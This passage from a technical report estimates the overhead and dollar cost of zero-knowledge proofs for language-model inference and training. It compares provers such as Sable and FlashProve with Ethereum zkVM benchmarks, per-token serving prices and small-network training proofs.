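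Another option is to store the committed numbers in fewer bits. Sable's softmax outputs have 10 bits, but each one fills a 31-bit field element. Binius, a proof system based on binary fields, can store a single bit as one bit and a byte as eight. But addition in these fields is XOR, so integer sums need extra steps. *Frontiers and Open Problems* notes that Binius's advantage shrinks for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. A language model's computation is mostly integer sums, so a prover would probably have to combine a binary field for the small values with another field for the matrix products.

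### Flock and the cost of proving a hash

Binary fields work best for hash functions, which consist of operations on bits. Rothblum describes Flock, a prover he built with Benedikt Bünz and William Wang, on the blog of the company Succinct. Flock draws on the theoretical work on constant overhead and proves large batches of the same Boolean circuit. XOR is addition in a binary field, so most of the work goes into checking the AND gates. Because the circuit repeats, Flock also avoids the machinery that general provers need to track memory and connect arbitrary gates.

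On one core of an Apple M4 Max processor, Flock takes about 170 times as long to prove SHA-256 as to compute it, and 245 times as long for Keccak, another standard hash function. The overhead would be higher compared with the fastest available code. Rothblum's baseline doesn't use Apple's special instructions for these functions, and it computes the hashes one at a time, which makes it harder for the processor to work on several values at once.

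Flock's improvement over earlier provers is clearer. It proves SHA-256 about 8 times faster than Binius64, the previous record holder, and BLAKE3 about 14 times faster. On ten cores of a laptop processor, it proves more than 660,000 runs of BLAKE3's core function per second. Solberg's circuit, which uses a 31-bit prime field, proves only slightly more on a data-center GPU, about 770,000 per second. This shows how much a prover's speed can depend on using a field that suits the computation. At Flock's speed, the 4.2 million runs needed to check a 4,096-token Sable proof would take about 6 seconds to prove, although the two systems would first need a way to work together.

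Flock's success doesn't directly lower the overhead for language models. Its overhead for hashes is higher than Sable's overhead for Qwen2.5-32B, which is 50 relative to Sable's own integer engine. This is true even though Flock is specialized for hashing and Sable is measured against a GPU's matrix units. Flock's prover can skip much less computation because hash functions have no large matrix products.

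For some uses, an overhead in the hundreds is already low enough. Rothblum cites a 2024 estimate by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, that proving 200,000 hashes per second would be enough for a quantum-resistant version of Ethereum. Flock proves more than three times that many on ten cores. A language model provider can tolerate less overhead, because every unit of overhead requires another GPU.

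### Overheads near or below one

An overhead of one is already possible if only the client needs to be convinced and the client helps with the computation. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the client runs part of the model itself and delegates large matrix products to a server.

Suppose a simple check of this type uses a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The client secretly picks the random numbers 5 and 1 and mixes the rows to get 5 · (1, 2) + 1 · (3, 4) = (8, 14). It can do this in advance. Later it sends the input (2, 1), and the server returns the product (4, 10). The client checks that 5 · 4 + 1 · 10 equals 8 · 2 + 14 · 1. Both sums are 30, but a false answer of (4, 11) would make the first sum 31. The server does no work beyond computing the product, and for a large matrix the client's check takes far less work than computing the product itself.

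*Maverick* reports that the server does no work beyond inference. But the client has to store data about the model and take part in every request. The check also depends on the client's secret, so its result can't convince anyone else. The extra work in FlashProve and Sable produces a proof that anyone can check later without taking part in the computation.

Whether such public proofs can have an overhead below one depends partly on what the overhead includes. If it includes the time to run the model, it can fall below one only if the prover has a faster way to run the model. The prover often does, because it can process a finished reply in a single pass. If the overhead includes only the added work, Thaler's proof of a matrix product already has an overhead of 0.007.

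No known theorem rules out similar numbers for whole models. Such a theorem would have to show that every possible proof system needs substantial extra work for rounding, softmax and the other steps between matrix products. *Frontiers and Open Problems* points out that researchers lack tight lower bounds even for the size of proofs. As models get wider, the work between the products grows more slowly than the matrix arithmetic, so in principle it could become negligible. At the widths and text lengths of current models, it still accounts for nearly all of the overhead.

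## What do general-purpose proving machines show about the trend?

The best-documented series of proving times comes from the Ethereum blockchain. Between early 2025 and July 2026, the GPU time needed to prove one block fell from about 16 minutes to 20 seconds. The provers are zkVMs, which can prove any ordinary program but are still far too slow for language models. At the speed of a leading zkVM in April 2026, proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B would take one GPU more than two months, compared with 92.5 seconds for Sable. AI provers can adopt some of the methods behind Ethereum's progress, but they have less room to speed up.

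### How a zkVM proves a program

A developer first compiles the program to a simple instruction set, usually RISC-V, whose instructions do things like add two numbers or load a value from memory. The zkVM then runs the program one instruction at a time and records every intermediate state in a trace, as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains. Equations over a finite field express the rules of the instruction set. For an addition, the output register must equal the sum of the two input registers modulo 2³², so inputs of 4,294,967,295 and 2 must give 1.

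Each row of the trace is one cycle of the emulated processor, and *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) notes that proving costs rise with the number of cycles. The trace of a long program doesn't fit in memory. Many zkVMs therefore cut the run into segments, prove each one separately and merge the proofs by recursion, according to a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt’s initial implementation*. The proofs must also show that each segment starts from the registers and memory the previous one left.

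Much of the trace records memory access rather than arithmetic. According to a presentation of the powdr-wasm zkVM, proving one Ethereum block on OpenVM, another zkVM, took 348 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The trace had 166.5 billion cells in 211 segments. Loads and stores filled 63.0 billion cells, more than the 55.4 billion for arithmetic and logic. A different instruction set, which moves fewer values through memory, reduced the time to 239 seconds.

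That test used no precompiles, which are special circuits for frequent operations. For example, a program can call a precompile for a hash function instead of running the function instruction by instruction. *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum* (Hagopian, 2025) explains that zkVMs use precompiles for the operations that are hardest to prove, mainly hashing and other cryptography. In a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* (2025), Justin Thaler estimates that GPUs and precompiles together can easily make Ethereum proofs 50 times faster. A fast proof of an Ethereum block is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the same zkVM would prove other programs.

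### The cost of proving an Ethereum block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and thousands of computers called validators repeat all its transactions to check it. If one machine proves that the block is correct, the validators only have to check the proof, which takes milliseconds. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, Gold (2025) set out the Ethereum Foundation's targets for proving blocks in real time. A prover should prove 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts.

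In 2024, proving a transaction with Succinct's general-purpose zkVM cost about $0.02 on a server with 64 processors, or roughly $2 to $3 per block. Polygon's custom circuits cost only $0.20 to $0.50 per block because they were specialized.

The table shows how the costs changed from 2025. The first row comes from Ethproofs (2025), an Ethereum Foundation team that tracks block proofs, and the second from The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. The others come from posts by Yi Sun of Axiom, which develops OpenVM: Sun (2025), *OpenVM is live on EthProofs*; Sun (2026), *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*; and Sun (2026), *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*. Energy is the number of GPUs times their rated power (450 watts for an RTX 4090 and 575 for an RTX 5090) times the proving time, the formula Ethproofs uses.

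| Date | Prover | GPUs | Average time | GPU time | Energy | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Early single-GPU provers | 1, probably RTX 4090 | 16 min | 960 s | 0.12 kWh | $1.69 |
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 | 10.3 s | 2,060 s | 0.26 kWh | — |
| October 2025 | OpenVM | 1 RTX 4090 | 2.5 min | 150 s | 0.019 kWh | Under $0.03 |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 RTX 5090 | 4.7 s | 75 s | 0.012 kWh | $0.01 |
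| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 5.0 s | 20 s | 0.003 kWh | — |

*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that costs fell 45-fold in nine months. A 45-fold fall from $1.69 would bring the cost to 3.8 cents, close to OpenVM's cost in October. But Ethproofs gives two different figures, a 15-fold fall and a fall from $1.69 to less than a cent, which is more than 169-fold.

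The drop in GPU time supports the lowest of these numbers. During 2025, most teams cut the time on a single GPU from 16 minutes to just under one minute, about 16-fold. If the $1.69 proof took 16 minutes, the GPU cost $6.34 per hour, while one cent for a one-minute proof implies $0.60 per hour. A lower assumed hourly price would then explain the remaining factor of about 10. Ethproofs originally used the list price of a similar cloud machine and later switched to the median rental price of an RTX 5090, typically $0.37 to $0.47 per hour. Proving itself therefore probably improved by closer to 16-fold than 45-fold, and part of that improvement came from faster GPUs.

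GPU time also depends on the size of the cluster. With 16 GPUs instead of 4, OpenVM 2.1 takes 2.4 seconds per block instead of 5.0, but it uses nearly twice as much GPU time. In the most reliable comparison, which uses 16 RTX 5090s and the same 7,200 blocks each time, OpenVM's average time per block fell from 4.7 seconds in April 2026 to 2.4 in July.

The number of GPUs needed to keep up with Ethereum also fell. The May 2025 cluster proved 93 percent of blocks within 12 seconds. Four Pillars says it had 160 GPUs, not 200, and values them at about $256,000. In September, a zkVM called Pico Prism reached 99.6 percent with 64 RTX 5090s, according to FXStreet's *Pico Prism proves 99.6% of ETH blocks in real time* (2025). By November, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reported 99.7 percent with 16. OpenVM 2.1 proves 99 percent of blocks within 9.7 seconds on four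 GPUs.

Ethereum validators don't yet rely on proofs from general-purpose proving machines. In October 2026, an Ethereum Foundation engineer ran one such machine, OpenVM, on a test network, where block proofs took six to seven seconds. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that the engineer told validators to keep executing blocks themselves.

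### Changing security and changing blocks

Many of the zkVMs in the 2025 results relied on unproven mathematical conjectures for their security, and researchers have since disproved some of these conjectures. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make an attack about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation therefore asked developers for 100 bits of provable security by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the second deadline to early December. OpenVM 2.1 meets the Foundation's targets for speed and power, but its 100 bits of security are still below the 128-bit target. Sable has a similar level of security, with a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, and also relies on proven bounds.

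Provers that rely on elliptic curves face a different risk. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a widely used cryptographic system (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Halvorsen (2026, *Buterin: Ethereum Validator Crypto No Longer Comfortably Safe*) identifies it as the curve BN254, which Solberg lists among the curves used in earlier language-model provers. Any prover that uses BN254 for its commitments would have to switch to another curve, and its published times would no longer apply.

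Fixing bugs can also make a prover slower, so Thaler considers zkVM speeds tentative until developers have formally verified the software. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a critical bug that their AI auditor found in an OpenVM library. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a malicious prover could fake the result of an elliptic-curve calculation. OpenVM's developers have fixed the bug.

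Ethereum's limit on computation per block, measured in gas, rose from 36 million in May 2025 to 60 million by July 2026. A planned upgrade would raise it to 200 million. If blocks filled the same share of the limit, proving one unit of gas became cheaper even faster than proving one block.

### Blocks that take unusually long to prove

Average proving times can hide blocks that take much longer. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’*, Buterin pointed out in May 2025 that even the worst-case block has to be proved within the time between blocks. Otherwise, someone could design "prover killers", blocks that stay within the gas limit but take too long to prove.

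*The Hunt* looked for such blocks in ordinary Ethereum traffic. For each proving team and each day, it fitted a line predicting proving time from gas, using a method that outliers hardly affect, and flagged the blocks far above the line. Fitting each day separately keeps a software upgrade from distorting the results. The study then paired each of the 228 flagged blocks with a normal block that the same team had proved at about the same time and whose gas was within 10 percent.

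The flagged blocks typically took two to four times as long to prove as their partners. They used much more of their gas on elliptic-curve operations and modular arithmetic, including 5.6 times as much on an operation called point evaluation. The study compared how often blocks used each operation, not how long each one took to prove, so the 5.6 figure doesn't show how long point evaluation takes to prove relative to its gas.

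In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani measured the proving time of individual operations directly, using test blocks that differed only in how many times they performed one operation. The blocks for addition, for example, performed it 0, 3, 5 or 10 times. The increase in proving time from one block to the next shows how long the added operations take to prove. On Succinct's zkVM, an elliptic-curve addition took about 930 nanoseconds per cycle to prove, and a simple stack operation took about 63. The number of cycles is therefore a poor guide to proving time, even within a single zkVM.

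Dense language models have no real equivalent of prover killers, because they perform the same operations on every text of a given length.

### A language model on a zkVM

Rothblum puts the overhead of zkVMs at four to six orders of magnitude over native execution. Proving all of Ethereum can still be affordable because the computation is so small. Thaler estimates that a full node does only about $25 worth of computing per year. Even with GPUs and precompiles, a year of proofs at one cent per block costs about $26,000, or roughly 1,000 times as much.

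A language model needs far more computation. On a standard processor benchmark, OpenVM 2.0 Beta proves 19.4 million cycles per second on one RTX 5090. If each multiplication took one cycle, 10¹⁴ multiplications would take

10¹⁴ / (19.4 × 10⁶ per second) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 60 days.

Running Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. At one instruction per multiplication, one GPU would need 79 days to prove them in a zkVM, 74,000 times as long as Sable needs on a GPU of the same generation. A cluster of 64 GPUs, which reaches 964 million cycles per second, would need about 38 hours. In practice, both would take longer because the program also has to add up the products and load the numbers. At four instructions per multiplication, one GPU would need more than ten months. Another zkVM would hardly change the result. ZKsync reports that its Airbender reaches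 21.8 million cycles per second on an H100, without recursion.

Sable is much faster than a zkVM because it doesn't have to record every multiplication. Its trace for these 4,096 tokens has 83 billion numbers, about half as many as in the trace of the single Ethereum block without precompiles.

Georghiades and Thaler, in *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, argue that a zkVM's regular structure allows optimizations that more than make up for its overhead compared with hand-optimized circuits. That may be true when the comparison is with circuits that also handle every operation individually, but not when it is with Thaler's method for matrix products.

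A zkVM could use that method too, as a precompile. But Thaler warns that passing data into and out of precompiles adds a lot of work. Even if the program loaded each of Qwen2.5-32B's weights only once, packed four to a word, it would need 8.1 billion load instructions. At OpenVM's speed, proving these would take about seven minutes, more than four times as long as Sable's entire proof. To avoid these loads, the precompile would have to read the committed weights directly and do nearly all the work itself. A zkVM is more useful for the ordinary code around a model, such as the tools an AI agent calls.

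### What AI provers can adopt

Recursion is the Ethereum method most useful for AI. OpenVM's proof of an entire block is smaller than 300 kB, while a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, more than 400 times as large. But joining many proofs safely is difficult. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that the components of a zkVM can each be sound while the connections between them are not, so they ask developers for a security argument that covers the whole system.

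Small fields also help, but Sable and FlashProve already use them, so only provers that still work with 254-bit numbers would gain much from switching. Clusters of consumer GPUs would be harder to adopt. Ethproofs reports that more than 90 percent of the clusters it tracks use RTX 5090s or are switching to them. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, and Sable needs 36.8 GiB even for its shortest test, so Sable would first have to split each layer into smaller parts.

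AI proving also lacks a public benchmark like Ethproofs, where many teams prove the same Ethereum blocks with software that others can run. An equivalent for language models could have teams use the same open model, text length and security level, and measure energy on one type of GPU.

Other sources of Ethereum's progress would help AI provers little. Sun attributes most of OpenVM's gain in July 2026 to running the program faster before proving it. Sable spends only about 8 of its 92.5 seconds running the model, so running it faster would save little time. Precompiles, which are circuits built for particular operations, don't help either, because a specialized AI prover already consists of such circuits. A 45-fold reduction would lower Sable's overhead from 200 to about 4, but encoding and hashing alone account for nearly 7 in its current design.

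Ethereum can also tolerate a higher overhead, because one proof saves thousands of validators from repeating the same work, whereas a proof of a chatbot's reply usually serves only one client.

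## What does a proved token cost next to a served one?

Proving Qwen2.5-32B inference on one GPU costs about $16 per million tokens. Serving the same model on the same GPU costs about $0.08 per million input tokens and $1.28 per million output tokens, so proving a token costs about 200 times as much as processing an input token and 12 times as much as generating an output token. That is too expensive for proving every chat reply, but it could be affordable for many audits, evaluations and disputes.

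### From seconds to dollars

Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for Sable's GPU. At that price, a 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents. The proof covers 4,096 tokens, so proving costs $15.68 per million tokens.

FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on an H100, so a million tokens take about 2.5 hours. At the same hourly price, proving them costs $6.24.

| Prover and model | Texts in one proof | Tokens per second | Cost per text | Cost per million tokens |
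|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 44 | 6.4 cents | $15.68 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 65 | 4.4 cents | $10.73 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 16,384 | 41 | 28 cents | $16.85 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 | 90 | 3.2 cents | $7.71 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | 111 | 0.64 cents | $6.24 |

Much longer texts would cost more per token. The earlier estimate of 14,000 seconds for 131,072 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B works out to about $10 per text, or $74 per million tokens.

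### Input and output tokens

Solberg also measured how fast SGLang serves Qwen2.5-32B in FP8 when it handles 32 requests at once, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512. It read all 131,072 prompt tokens in 14.6 seconds and then wrote 542 tokens per second. At $2.50 per hour, this gives:

- Input: 14.6 s × 0.069 cents per second / 131,072 tokens = $0.077 per million tokens
- Output: 0.069 cents per second / 542 tokens per second = $1.28 per million tokens

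Writing a token thus costs about 17 times as much as reading one. Proving costs nearly the same for both, because the prover handles the finished text in one pass. The ratio of proving cost to serving cost therefore depends on how much of the text the model wrote. The table shows this ratio for 4,096 total tokens, assuming the server writes at a constant speed.

| Prompt | Reply | Serving | Sable proof | Ratio |
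|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,080 tokens | 16 tokens | 0.034 cents | 6.4 cents | 191 |
| 3,584 | 512 | 0.093 cents | 6.4 cents | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.28 cents | 6.4 cents | 23 |
| 512 | 3,584 | 0.46 cents | 6.4 cents | 14 |

Relative to serving, proving seems least expensive when a model writes a long reply to a short prompt, as reasoning models often do, and most expensive when it summarizes a long document.

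Like the overhead, the ratio is lower when a server handles few requests at once. With one request at a time, SGLang generates 25.3 tokens per second, which costs about $27 per million tokens, more than the proof. Large providers handle many requests at once. insideHPC's *AI Inference* (2025) reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reached 72,000 tokens per second on Llama 4 Maverick in its highest-throughput configuration. That is 9,000 per GPU, or about $0.08 per million tokens at $2.50 per GPU-hour. FlashProve costs about 80 times as much, or 40 times if a Blackwell GPU rents for $5 per hour. Proving every token from that server would take about 650 H100s.

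Retail prices are in a similar range. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A request with 4,096 input tokens and 512 output tokens would cost a customer 0.14 cents. A Sable proof for a text of that length would cost about 7.2 cents, or 50 times as much. OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size, so a proof of Luna itself could cost more or less.

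### The price of a checked token

FlashProve costs $6.24 per million tokens processed, but by default each proof checks the choice of only one token. Each checked token therefore costs 0.64 cents, or $6,400 per million. The table compares the options for a 500-token reply.

| Proof | Total cost | Reply tokens checked | Cost per million checked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default | 0.64 cents | 1 | $6,400 |
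| FlashProve, a separate proof for each token | $3.20 | 500 | $6,400 |
| FlashProve, optional setting with a looser test | 0.64 cents | 500 | $13 |
| Sable, in a text of 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents | 500 | $128 |

The third row assumes that the optional setting adds no proving time. Sable costs 2.5 times as much as FlashProve per token processed, but its exact check of a whole reply costs one-fiftieth as much as 500 separate FlashProve proofs. Ten FlashProve proofs at random positions cost 6.4 cents, the same as one Sable proof, and are enough to expose most model substitutions.

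### Attestable's published figures

The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved a problem others considered impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares that announcement with the company's technical post. For Gemma 4 31B on one H100, the post reports 53 tokens per second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. At $2.50 per hour for the H100, that is about $13 and $9 per million tokens, roughly a fifth less than Sable.

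Attestable's proofs are also much smaller, at 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and take 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to verify, so sending and checking them would add little to the cost. The company doesn't name its proof system or publish a soundness analysis, so outsiders can't assess its claim of 100 bits of security. It also doesn't report the prover's memory use. As noze points out, nobody outside the company could rerun the benchmarks in mid-August, and Attestable calls the results alpha. The prover handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of Gemma 4 31B's limit, and rounds the inputs of matrix products to 8-bit integers.

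### What the price leaves out

**Delay.** At the FlashProve speeds that Razzaq reports, the trade-off between waiting time and price is:

| Requests in a batch | Proving time | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 s | 4.1 cents |
| 24 | 3.7 min | 0.64 cents |
| 64 | 8.9 min | 0.58 cents |

Getting a proof in one minute instead of four thus costs more than six times as much. The provider also has to collect enough requests to fill a batch. If one request arrives every ten seconds, collecting 24 takes another four minutes.

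Pogorelec reports 290 GB of host memory per prover. At that rate, eight FlashProve provers on an eight-GPU server would need about 2.3 TB unless they shared a copy of the weights. A rental price usually includes a fixed amount of host memory per GPU, so a server with enough may cost more than $2.50 per GPU-hour.

The text of a 1,024-token request is about 4 KB, while its FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB. A service handling a million such requests per day would send 18.8 TB of proofs daily. If data transfer costs 5 cents per gigabyte, sending one proof costs 0.09 cents, about 15 percent of the cost of making it. At that price, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens would cost 0.7 cents to send, and it would take 11 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second.

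Checking a Sable proof takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. If a core costs 5 cents per hour, the check costs about 0.03 cents, roughly the same as SGLang's pass over the same text on a GPU. Checking the proof therefore saves little money compared with running the model, but it doesn't require a GPU.

Serving the integer model makes the answers slightly less accurate. On MMLU, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8 percent, compared with 83.2 for the original and 83.0 for an FP8 version. The integer version of Qwen3-32B also began more of its answers with a long step-by-step discussion, which makes them more expensive to serve and prove. It did so on 527 of 1,319 math problems, compared with 92 for the original.

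### Which uses can bear the cost?

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could support consumer products, internal security and checks on whether companies comply with requirements to pace AI development. These uses need very different numbers of proofs.

A chat request with 4,096 tokens of prompt and 512 of reply costs about 0.1 cents to serve and 7.2 cents to prove. Proving 280 such requests would use up a customer's $20 monthly payment, while serving them would cost 27 cents. FlashProve would need about 107 GPUs and $6,400 per day to check one token in each of a million daily 1,024-token requests. Few providers would accept these costs for every ordinary chat reply.

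If clients ask for proofs of a random 1 percent of requests, the average cost of proving falls to about 0.07 cents per request. But the provider can't know in advance which requests they will choose, so it has to serve all of them with the slower integer model. In Solberg's test with 32 requests at once, this raised the serving cost from 0.10 to 0.17 cents per request, an increase about equal to the average cost of proving. Proving even fewer requests would save little unless the integer model became faster.

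A small sample can still catch frequent cheating. If a provider uses the wrong model for a tenth of its requests, Sable proofs of 44 randomly chosen requests would have a 99 percent chance of exposing it and would cost about $3.20.

**Audits and evaluations.** Proving a whole benchmark is already affordable. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and the prompts in Solberg's test average about 700 tokens. Each answer is a single letter, which suits FlashProve's default of checking one token. Proving all the answers would take one H100 about 36 hours and cost about $90, although the prover couldn't handle prompts longer than 1,024 tokens. GSM8K requires whole worked answers, which Sable can check. Proving its prompts and answers, about 2 million tokens in total, would cost roughly $20 to $30 at Sable's rates. An evaluator could then show that the published scores belong to the committed model, but would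 still have to trust that the provider hadn't trained it on the test questions.

If a reply might be disputed, a provider can keep the prompt, reply and random seed, and make a proof only if someone questions it. Even proving each token of a 500-token reply separately with FlashProve would take 77 minutes on one GPU and cost $3.20, which is negligible in a legal dispute. A bank that uses a model to assess loans could wait a few minutes for a proof before acting on the answer. Text length is a more serious limit than time or cost for these uses, because contracts and medical records often exceed 16,000 tokens.

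### Cheaper evidence

Trusted hardware adds only about 20 percent to the cost of inference on an H100, according to *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language-model services. That would bring the 0.1-cent request to 0.12 cents. The client has to trust the chip maker. The client also has to assume that nobody tampers with the chip, because Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

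*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adds 0.97 percent to the prover's time and 0.12 percent to the verifier's for Llama 2. The provider commits to the model's intermediate values and later opens some of them from the layers that matter most for the output. The method assumes that someone generated its public parameters honestly and kept the secret behind them from the provider. The cryptography guarantees only that the opened values match the commitment. The guarantee that the reply is correct is statistical, because catching a wrong reply depends on which layers the verifier checks.

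Activation fingerprints also take little storage or compute. Ong and colleagues' method stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 4 KB for a 512-token reply. The verifier's pass over the text costs about 0.04 cents for the 4,608-token request. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare the reply's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model. Song notes that both approaches assume the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed.

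This assumption is easy to meet for models with public weights. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run Sable's integer model over a finished 4,096-token text for about 0.09 cents, while a proof costs 6.4 cents. Even if verification were free, the proof would save computation overall only if more than about 75 parties wanted to check the same reply. With closed weights, clients can't rerun the model, so a proof is worth its higher price mainly when they also don't want to trust the chip maker or an auditor who has the weights.

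## What does it cost to prove training?

A full proof of the training run behind Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3 billion GPU-hours at the proving rates of late 2026, roughly 100 times as many as the run itself. This estimate extrapolates from proofs of inference, because researchers have proved complete training steps only for networks with about 10 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, they have proved single steps of a restricted kind of fine-tuning.

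### What training adds to inference

A training step begins with a forward pass, so its trace includes everything an inference proof has to cover. If a layer computes Y = XW, and G measures how the prediction error would change with each entry of Y, the backward pass adds two more products:

gradient of the weights = XᵀG

error passed to the layer below = GWᵀ

where T means swapping rows and columns. Suppose a layer has one output with the weights 3 and 4, and its input is (1, 2). The output is 11. If G is 0.5, the gradient of the weights is (0.5, 1), and the layer below receives (1.5, 2).

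Thaler's sumcheck method proves the matrix products in the backward pass as easily as those in the forward pass. The numbers computed between the products take more work to prove, because the model has to round the errors after each product and the backward pass through softmax produces at least one more number for every pair of tokens. The prover must commit to these numbers and prove the rounding with lookups.

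The optimizer then changes every weight. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of g². In simplified form, with typical constants and a learning rate η, the update is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − η · m / √v

The prover has to show that each square root and division is correct. It also has to carry both averages into the next step, so it commits to three numbers per parameter instead of one.

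These numbers need more precision than the ones used in inference. Suppose an integer model stores its weights as multiples of 1/256, and each step should lower one weight by 0.0001. Every change rounds to zero, so after 1,000 steps the weight hasn't changed, when it should be 0.1 lower. Trainers avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. In a proof, precise numbers can cause wrapping. The product of a 24-bit error and an 8-bit weight can take 32 bits, already too many for Sable's 31-bit field. The prover would have to split the errors into smaller pieces or use a larger field.

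Training changes the weights at every step, so the prover has to commit to them again each time, whereas in inference one commitment serves millions of requests. Each step's proof must also start from the same weights and optimizer averages that the previous step's proof ended with, and a large run has up to a million steps. The proof also has to fix the order of the training data and any random choices, since these affect the result.

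### Complete training steps for small networks

Garg and colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that their early measurements helped identify which parts of training take longest to prove. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) considers their approach practical for simple models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression turns one weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, so training it doesn't involve passing errors back to lower layers.

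Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, proved training steps for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Their main obstacle was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and, in the backward pass, blocks the error wherever it did so. For each input z, the prover commits to its absolute value a and to a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover both passes:

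- z = a(2s − 1)
- output = a · s
- error passed down = incoming error · s

If z is −5, then a is 5 and s is 0. The first equation gives −5, and both the output and the error passed down are 0. The prover uses a random number to combine the three equations and proves them together.

Because the prover has committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, it doesn't have to prove the layers in order. zkDL stacks all matrix products of the same shape, including those from different training steps, and proves the stack with one sumcheck. With 8 layers and 100 steps, stacking the 800 products adds only about 10 rounds to the sumcheck for a single product. The proof stays small, but the prover still has to commit to all the values.

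Sun and colleagues report that zkDL takes less than one second to prove each update on a batch of 64 images. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* gives tens of seconds for a network of this size, so the time may depend on the version or the settings.

Kaizen is slower, but its proof covers the whole training history and never grows. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues present their design in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). After each training step, the prover commits to the new weights and uses sumchecks to prove that they follow from the old weights and the current batch of data. Recursion then merges this proof with the one for all earlier steps, and the trainer doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps there will be. The recursion would normally take the most work, because the prover must verify openings of large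 commitments inside another proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that Kaizen reduces this work by aggregating the commitments. According to Abbaszadeh and colleagues, Kaizen is 43 times faster than generic recursion and needs at most 1/224 as much additional memory.

Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, in batches of 16 images. Its preprint reports a proving time of 22 minutes per training step, while *zkLLMPoT* cites about 15 minutes. The proof is 1.36 MB, and checking it takes 0.1 seconds regardless of the number of steps. But at 15 minutes per step, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take 33 days.

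*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and reuse the same weights at each position. Its prover uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs from successive steps. For a network with 12 million parameters, the prover takes 70.1 seconds per step, 8.5 times as fast as a baseline that uses ordinary recursion. The final proof is 165 KB and takes 20 milliseconds to verify.

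Differentially private training limits the influence of each example by capping the size of its gradient and adding random noise, and the prover also has to show that the trainer did both. *zkLLMPoT* cites about 100 hours of proving for such a run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A more recent prover in Xia and colleagues' survey takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters.

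### Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters

*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes the first prover to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates in fine-tuning a large language model. It proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, which has 26.2 million weights, the addition might be the product of a 5,120 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 5,120 matrix, which together have only 81,920 weights.

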